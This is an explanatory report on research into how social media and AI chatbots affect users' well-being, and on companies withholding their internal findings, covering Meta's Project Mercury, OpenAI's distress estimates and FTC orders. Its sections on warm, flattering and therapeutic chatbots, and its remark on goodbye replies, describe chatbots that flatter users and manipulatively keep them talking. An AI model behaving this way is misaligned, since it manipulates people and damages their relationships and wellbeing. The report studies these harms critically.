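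In *Science*, Orben and Matias describe a cycle, summarised here from the University of Cambridge's account. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to academics, who lack money and data. The academics cannot produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to justify regulation. With little regulation, companies have little reason to pay for safety research. Orben and Matias add that some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to this research without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the work needed to produce that evidence.

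The argument explains how evidence can be delayed for decades even if every scientist involved works hard. It fits OpenAI less well than some other companies, because OpenAI helped run one of the first large trials of its own chatbot. Companies are not the only cause of weak evidence. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, blame persistent shortcomings in the research on young people and the internet, and argue that researchers should correct these before a wave of similar studies on AI arrives.

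### What people gained by leaving Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their pool of 2,743 people was far larger than those in most earlier experiments, which they list in an appendix. In one, 63 students looked at either their own profile or a mirror for three minutes. In another, 84 women spent 20 minutes either browsing Facebook or researching ocelots. A Danish experiment published in 2016 had 1,095 participants but lasted only a week.

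In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Many used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

The effects were smaller in the 2020 experiments. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. The control groups also stayed off the platforms for the first week, so these figures compare six weeks of abstinence with one. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes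 they tested. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a few weeks without either app makes the average adult much happier. They provide little evidence about teenagers, who did not take part. Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, but did not publish it.

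Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether social media harms teenagers, partly because different methods give different answers. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that studies of people's ordinary use often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviewers usually trust the trials more and conclude that the concern is overstated.

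Both kinds of study are open to doubt. A survey may find that heavy users are more depressed because depressed teenagers spend more time online, or because a third factor, such as bullying at school, causes both. A trial avoids this problem but typically removes one person from a network that everyone else still uses. A girl who quits Instagram on her own may lose touch with her friends. If her whole school quit, the friends might meet in person instead, and no trial that assigns individuals can measure that. Most trials are also too short to detect an effect that takes years to develop.

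Some researchers therefore give weight to other evidence, such as the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in After Babel, the newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, cites such testimony, including a 2025 Pew survey in which 44 percent of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents see changes in sleep and mood that a questionnaire can miss, but news coverage may influence what they blame, and they cannot know how their child would have fared without a phone.

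### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT much earlier in its life. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of real use with a randomised trial. For the analysis of real use, software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence, without anyone reading them. In November 2024, OpenAI also showed some users a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 from a random selection of voice mode users.

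The two groups gave similar survey answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group regarded it as a friend. The survey cannot establish how common these feelings are, because people chose whether to answer it. Among about 6,000 heavy users whose records the researchers examined, most rarely showed emotional signs in their conversations, but a few showed them in more than half. An average over all users would hide these few people almost completely.

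For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

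On average, participants were less lonely by the end of the study but also socialised less. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because no group went without a chatbot and the time of year may have affected people's social lives.

The researchers have given two accounts of whether the type of chatbot mattered. Phang and colleagues adjusted for time spent and reported that voice users had better outcomes than text users. In a revised account of the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues found no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The revised conclusion is safer because people spent more time with the voice versions, and adjusting for something that the treatment itself changes can create a difference or hide one.

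In the best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more ended a month-long study lonelier, more dependent on it and with less human contact. But Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it. People who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so isolation may lead to heavier use as well as result from it. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting point, which deals with part of this problem but not with events during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot does no harm.

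The link was also modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5 percent of the differences between people. The link might have looked different if the 61 percent of recruits who did not finish had stayed. A trial could separate the explanations by randomly assigning amounts of use. An ethics board may hesitate to approve hours of daily chat for lonely people, but asking existing users to stop is easier to defend.

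### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 625 American ChatGPT users conducted between May and July 2026. Half were to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

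The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, so companionship is unlikely to explain the result. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. The group's working hours did not change significantly. Neither did their emotional state, although a trial this size would usually miss an effect as small as the one found for Facebook.

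There are several reasons for caution. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant estimate tends to be too high, because a lower one would not have reached significance. Participants also knew which group they were in. Those in the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, while those in the control group could earn less than $6. This difference may be why 26 percent of the control group dropped out, compared with only 14 percent of the others.

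Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations among the roughly 440 people who answered. By then, the ChatGPT records that participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups, which makes a lasting effect harder to explain. The benefit was greater for people who had held an account longer, but it did not depend on how much time they had spent with AI each day. That is hard to reconcile with reading the OpenAI and MIT results as proof that each extra hour of use does harm.

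### Warm, flattering and therapeutic chatbots

Other researchers have varied how the chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to create five versions, ranging from colder to warmer. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

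In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. But the gap in attachment, measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended, widened over the month and averaged about 6 points. The researchers classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would fall into this group.

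Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a warm chatbot had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Their estimates make an average effect of more than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. They also conclude that ratings from single conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. This is a weakness of the short tests that companies use to choose models.

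Flattery from chatbots may affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that experiment, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When the researchers offered a choice of chatbot styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

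Some chatbots help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which students used Flourish, the wellness app that, in the farewell tests, never pressured users to stay. After six weeks, their positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's, several times the gain from leaving Facebook. This was the main improvement. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. Participants found the word games more habit-forming than the chats.

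The longest of these studies, by Zhang and colleagues, followed people for about a year but had no random assignment. Adults who kept using Character.AI intensively, kept confiding in it or kept treating it as a companion had slightly lower well-being at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people. The researchers measured contact with people, chatbot use and final well-being in the same survey, so they cannot establish which changed first. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, largely because many had left the recruitment website.

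Chatbots plausibly replace some human contact, since a randomised trial and a year-long survey, by Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, point the same way. The evidence that ordinary use makes people unhappier is much weaker. Almost all of it concerns adults, so the effect on teenagers is as uncertain for chatbots as it is for social media.

### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

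A chatbot could have no effect on the average user and still seriously harm a few. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. If an update doubled the share of users who developed such a problem from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, researchers might try to detect the change by comparing the old version with the new one.

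They would first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80 percent chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 for 80 percent power. With *p*₁ = 0.0007 and *p*₂ = 0.0014, the part in square brackets is about 0.0021 and the squared difference is 0.00000049. The study therefore needs about 33,600 people per group, or 67,200 in total.

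For a difference in averages of *d* standard deviations, the corresponding formula is *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*². The table compares the two kinds of problem. Surveying the same people several times can reduce the number of people needed to detect a difference in averages.

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
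| 0.06 standard deviations | 4,360 |
| A rise from 0.07% to 0.14% | 33,600 |

The OpenAI and MIT trial had 981 participants. If they had been split into two equal groups, and one group had twice the other's risk, the researchers could have expected about 0.3 cases of harm in one group and 0.7 in the other. The chance of seeing no cases at all would have been more than one in three. A trial large enough to detect the doubled risk, with the same dropout rate, would have to recruit about 174,000 people. About 67,000 of them would finish, and paying each the $100 that this trial paid would come to $6.7 million, before any other expenses.

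A doubling would affect an additional 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 840,000 people. OpenAI could fill both groups with about one in every 18,000 of its weekly users, though it would also need a reliable way to recognise the harm.

Outsiders can study rare harms more cheaply by starting with people who have already suffered them. In a case-control study, researchers compare the past exposures of patients with those of similar people who stayed well. A few hundred patients may be enough. But memories of old conversations are unreliable, and researchers usually can't access the chat records that could replace them.

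### Faster research on a faster product

The table compares how long research took after each product reached 100 million users. The ChatGPT date is based on an outside estimate of monthly use.

| Milestone | Facebook | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million users | August 2008 | January 2023 |
| Results of a well-being experiment with about 1,000 people | 2016, after about 8 years | March 2025, after 2.2 years |
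| Results of a deactivation experiment of at least two weeks | January 2019, after 10.4 years | November 2026, after 3.8 years |

Research on chatbots has taken considerably fewer years than research on social media did. The researchers could reuse questionnaires and methods from the earlier work, and they released their papers online without waiting for a journal. OpenAI's participation also saved time on the first trial. This comparison makes that trial look slightly better than it was, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, whereas the Danish experiment had a group that left Facebook.

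The products have changed faster still. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users shortly before the OpenAI and MIT results appeared, and three times as many by September 2026. OpenAI replaced the default model five months after those results. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. A result can therefore become outdated because chatbots have become warmer since the study. Rapid product change is a bigger problem than slow research, so researchers would still be behind if they did the same studies a few months sooner.

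### Acting before certainty

Orben and Matias propose that researchers and governments test remedies without waiting for proof of harm. Under their "minimum viable evidence" system, a panel would decide how much evidence is enough to begin testing. The panel could include affected communities, members of the public or a "science court" of experts who assess a question quickly. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence. This would give companies that want a higher threshold a reason to cooperate.

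They also want public registries of harm, like the systems that collect reports of car crashes or polluted rivers. Officials could add the role of technology to existing records of deaths and domestic violence. Another proposal is modeled on chemistry, where an independent body ranks products by potential harm so that buyers can choose safer ones. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which discusses how the public could help, criticizes scientists for alienating people in urgent trouble by telling them to wait for more evidence.

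A registry can give early warning, but it is a poor measure of how common a harm is. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, by Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), describes a faster system. The researchers, working at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that appeared to describe harm from AI. They could follow new complaints as they grew, such as grief over discontinued companions and breaches of privacy by AI agents. But in a sample they checked by hand, about 30 percent of the posts the model had selected did not qualify. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the public. Complaints can also rise after a news story even if injuries do not.

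Lower thresholds will also produce more false alarms. A regulator that restricted companion chatbots on weak evidence could take away something that helps lonely people. Companies may have legitimate reasons, such as privacy, to refuse a researcher's request, so a rule that treats every refusal as obstruction would be unfair. Mansfield and colleagues emphasize the quality of research, and many quick, weak studies could prolong the argument about chatbots as they did the one about social media.

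These objections are strongest against permanent bans. Orben and Matias would require less evidence to start testing a remedy, and a test can end if the remedy does not work. The amount of evidence required should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. As a rough rule, acting makes sense when the probability of harm, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, outweighs the drawbacks of acting. If OpenAI thought an update had only a 10 percent chance of doubling the rare problem above, the expected harm would still be 84,000 additional cases among its weekly users. Delaying the update for two weeks to check would do far less harm.

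By this standard, existing evidence is enough to justify removing manipulative replies to a goodbye. Experiments have shown that these replies keep people talking against their stated wishes, and users lose almost nothing without them. The evidence also justifies testing models for sycophancy over several weeks before release, because people's first impressions of sycophantic models poorly predict later effects. Teenagers would lose far more if they were all kept off general-purpose chatbots, since most use them for schoolwork and other ordinary tasks. A government should want stronger evidence before imposing that restriction, such as repeated trials with teenagers or a case-control study linking serious harm to particular chatbot behaviour.

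A company could collect some of this evidence while it introduces a protection. It could give a random half of its users break reminders or a model that flatters them less, then ask both halves about their sleep and friendships three months later. It would then learn whether the protection worked before extending it to everyone.

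## Company research kept from the public

A company that researches its own product also decides who sees the results. Meta paid researchers for years to study its effects on teenagers, and the public learned of their most unfavourable findings from a leak and then from lawsuits. Chatbot companies have disclosed more about their users' distress, and sooner, but they also choose which figures to publish.

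### What Instagram's researchers found

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen had copied before she left Facebook. Some of the documents were slide presentations from 2019 and 2020 in which Instagram's researchers summarised surveys and interviews with teenagers. On one slide they wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." On another they wrote that teenagers had blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression.

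The first slide overstated its finding, because the researchers had asked only girls who already said they had body image problems. About 32 percent of those girls said that Instagram made the problem worse, 22 percent said it helped, and the rest saw no effect. Facebook pointed this out when it released annotated copies of two presentations later that month. It added that on 11 other problems, such as loneliness and sadness, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

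Facebook's correction was fair, and a survey of what teenagers blame for their problems cannot establish the cause. But a third of the girls with body image problems is a large group, and Facebook had not hinted at this finding in public. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. That August two senators asked whether the company's own research had ever found harm to young people. According to the Journal, Facebook left the Instagram studies out of its reply and said it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

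Confidentiality does help researchers write candidly, since those who expect their slides to appear in a newspaper will write more guarded ones. That is a good reason to keep a draft private, but a poor reason to leave a finding out of an answer to Congress. Publication also led Facebook to pause its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, less than two weeks after the first article about Instagram and teenagers.

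### Project Mercury

The leaked slides mostly recorded opinions, but Meta had also run an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. In 2020, people in the study, called Project Mercury, stopped using Facebook for a week. Afterwards, participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others, according to internal documents described in a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

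The documents came to light in a lawsuit by school districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The districts allege that Meta stopped the research, did not publish it, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. They quote one researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee feared that Meta would look like the tobacco industry, "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), an earlier version of the Reuters story published in The Jakarta Post, stated that staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. The later version attributes that view to one staff member and does not mention Clegg.

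Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". When the story appeared, the underlying documents were not public, so outsiders could not check how many people took part or how large the effects were.

The flaw that Meta described is real, because participants know that they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better. But every deactivation experiment has this weakness, and academic researchers publish their results anyway and discuss the problem. Meta's staff helped academics run the larger deactivation experiments of autumn 2020, which found only a small improvement after six weeks without Facebook. Mercury is therefore unlikely to have proved severe harm to the average user, but publishing it would have given researchers another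 experiment more than four years before the 2020 results came out.

Mercury may matter more as evidence of what Meta knew. The school districts allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Reuters did not report that Mercury's participants were teenage girls, so the answer may have been literally true. To be candid, though, Meta would still have had to mention an experiment on the same question with other users.

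### How lawsuits brought documents out

During discovery in an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Companies usually hand over internal documents under a court order that keeps them confidential. Lawyers then quote from them in filings with the sensitive parts blacked out, and a judge decides which parts to reveal. The passages about Mercury appeared in an unredacted filing in November 2025, five years after the experiment. Meta asked the court to strike the documents, and Stone said the company objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

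Discovery can force a company to produce internal documents it would never volunteer. The plaintiffs' lawyers pick the passages that help their case, and a trial gives the company a chance to put those passages in context. The first jury trial over social media addiction took place in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley, had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was about nine or 11 (reports differ).

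On March 25 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta's share is therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. California law allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury must have found at least one of these in addition to negligence.

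Jurors saw one Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are evidence of Meta's interest in children below its age limit, but they are not direct evidence of whether it hid research about harm.

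Zuckerberg decided against a broader ban on beauty filters because he did not find the research on harm compelling. Another executive, whose daughter had suffered from body dysmorphia, disagreed in an email, writing, "There won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years," according to *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*. The executive was in effect warning Zuckerberg that waiting for proof meant deciding against the ban.

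The companies argued that nobody had proved social media causes mental illness, and that Kaley's medical records described abuse at home. Her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury did not have to decide whether the apps had created her problems, and it made no separate finding about suppressed research. In early June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube also plans to appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

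### "Don't ask, don't tell"

More internal evidence emerged in August 2026, when Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had worked on safety, testified in the states' case against the company in Oakland. He said Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell." He also said that Meta had one of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for checking accounts it suspected of belonging to young children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

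Béjar gave a commercial explanation, telling jurors that Meta would find its future users wherever the youngest children were, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). Not knowing users' ages also had a legal advantage, because it reduces a company's duties under COPPA. Meta rejected the states' claims, and its lawyer, Paul Schmidt, pointed out that many users have no identity document or credit card to verify their age.

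Lahiri (2026) reports in *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* that the states also accused Meta of interfering with its own mental health research. Béjar testified that, judging by internal surveys about bad experiences, the company's public reports on rule-breaking content could understate the risk to users by a factor of up to 100. The reports measure how often people see posts that break Meta's rules, whereas the surveys asked people what had happened to them, including things the rules allow, so the figures could differ widely even if both were accurate. Meta could have published both sets of figures. Schmidt told the jury that Meta had a record of sharing information about harm.

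A week into the trial, jurors saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers had redacted critical teen safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram (MLex (2026)). If the complaint was accurate, the lawyers were keeping research from the executive best placed to act on it as well as from the public. Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency on the witness stand. Meta then settled with the states, so the jury never ruled on any of this testimony.

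### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

Haugen's leak revealed Facebook's research on teenagers when Facebook was 17 years old. On October 27, 2025, when ChatGPT was not yet three, OpenAI voluntarily published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users showed signs of serious distress. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

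| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers cannot be added together. The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

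OpenAI's staff wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and analysed a statistical sample of conversations. Detection software misses some real cases and flags some false ones, and when a problem is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 500 of every million users, or 0.05 percent, show signs of psychosis. Software that finds 80 percent of them will flag 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everybody else, that adds about 300 people, for a total of 700, or 0.07 percent. The estimate is then 40 percent too high, and three in seven of the people flagged do not have the problem. If the rate of false alarms doubles to 0.06 percent, the estimate rises to 0.10 percent with no change in the users.

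OpenAI explained this difficulty in a footnote but did not give its own error rates. It counted users in a single week, so the number over a year will be higher unless the same people show signs every week. The figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of the people counted would have been ill without it. They may also leave out people whose delusions the software did not recognise. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

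In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its October update had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65 to 80 percent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller reduction, of 39 to 52 percent, and agreed with one another about 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also disclosed that the version of GPT-5 it released in August gave the desired answer in only 27 percent of its mental health tests, compared with 92 percent after the update. OpenAI had chosen hard cases for these tests, so the model did better in ordinary conversations, but publishing the 27 percent figure still suggests that the company was not intent on hiding its failures.

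OpenAI warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved, but it does not appear to have published new ones. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) covered new tests, parental controls and lawsuits. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe answers in test conversations about suicide had improved by 39 to 50 percent, depending on the test. In September, the company released MentalHealthBench, a set of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts, which other developers can use to test their models (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)).

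Such tests measure how a model answers, so they cannot show whether more or fewer users are in distress than in October 2025. Since then, OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, introduced ads and passed one billion weekly users. The company does publish other figures drawn from its users' activity. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts how often people use ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 percent, or 20,000 in every million, use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

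### What other chatbot companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most comparable research. In January 2026, its researchers reported on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which they had checked for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. This is a share of conversations, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of users. Users rated conversations with the potential for distortion more highly than others, which is an awkward finding for any company that trains models on user approval.

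Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, released on December 2, 2026, describes a study of about 2,000 Claude users. Their well-being was more closely linked to how they approached AI, such as how deliberately they used it, than to how much they used Claude. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, though researchers have found the same pattern with video games and phones. These are associations, and people who are doing well may find it easier to use any technology deliberately.

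Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI do not appear to have published similar estimates for their own chatbots. Google researchers collected reports of AI harm from Reddit, but the public posts they used covered many companies' products, so their study gives no rate for Gemini. xAI has published scores for Grok's sycophancy, but these come from tests. Meta's leaked rulebook records what its staff allowed chatbots to write, not what users experienced. Character.AI gave some users risk scores, and this became public because the scores were among the data for sale in its bankruptcy.

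None of this shows that the four companies are hiding bad results. They may never have done the research, may have found little, or may distrust their own estimates. Character.AI at least had some relevant data. Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld its research or never did any, and never doing any may be no better for users.

### Signs of withholding and of not looking

There is direct evidence that OpenAI did not look for distress among its users until 2025. In March of that year, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had, or was revealing the mysteries of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

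OpenAI had reason to study its chatbots' effects on users earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger tested its technology on questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI's staff again discussed how a model might manipulate people. Privacy was a legitimate concern, because few users want a company to go through their most personal conversations. But a less intrusive method was available by early 2025. For its study with MIT, OpenAI used software to search millions of chats without anyone reading them.

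The evidence that OpenAI withheld research concerns economics. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible damage to the economy. At least two members of the economic research team had left partly for this reason, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, said when he left in 2024 that he could no longer easily publish on every subject he cared about.

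OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope and that the team "conducts rigorous analysis". In an internal message, an executive said OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but argued that, as the leading company in the field, it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes" (Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). By that reasoning, OpenAI could publish unfavourable research if it also presented a solution, which could delay a finding until someone has one. The reports concern jobs, so they are at most indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats research on mental health.

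*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the New York Times in November 2026. According to the document, people seek life advice in about 15 percent of conversations, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the chatbot's relationship advice could inflame emotions.

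In September 2025 OpenAI and academic economists had reported that only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, while the internal document implies about 7 percent of conversations. The figures may be consistent, because one counts messages and the other whole conversations, and the categories and dates differ. But anyone who relied on the published figure would have thought such use much rarer. OpenAI may yet publish the newer analysis, so the leak is evidence of unpublished research, not of a decision to withhold it.

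Courts may settle some of these questions. In early 2026 a California court combined mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and in June state attorneys general demanded internal documents on subjects including the safety of minors (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). PBS reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and that its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. At least eight states followed with lawsuits in October, alleging that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

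### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

A regulator can ask for research without waiting for a lawsuit. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders also covered how the companies earn money from engagement, approve characters, and handle personal information from conversations. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land.

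The commission issued the orders under section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The orders are therefore well suited to finding out which companies have studied harm. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, still described the report as forthcoming and said it could give legislators empirical evidence in place of anecdotes (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

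The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and streaming companies in December 2020 but did not publish its staff report until September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029, when few people would still be using the models it described.

In October 2026 the FTC also sent civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the subpoenas concern recent security incidents and possible violations of consumer protection law, and that the agency plans to make executives testify. This investigation is separate from the study on children and could lead to a lawsuit. It may also produce documents about how the companies test their products.

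### Why a company might prefer not to know

The plaintiffs' lawyers got some of their best material from Project Mercury. If Meta had never run the project, they could not quote a researcher who believed that Facebook caused harm. A company that studies whether its products cause harm may therefore create evidence against itself, and its executives can foresee this.

Suppose a study costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding harm. If it does, the company can fix the problem early and save $10 million, but the finding also adds $50 million to its expected legal losses. On average, the study would leave the company $14 million worse off (0.3 × (10 − 50) − 2 = −14). A company that cared only about money would not run it, even if its users would benefit greatly. A fine of more than $14 million for failing to do the study would reverse the decision, as would a rule that reduced the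 added legal loss to less than about $3.3 million.

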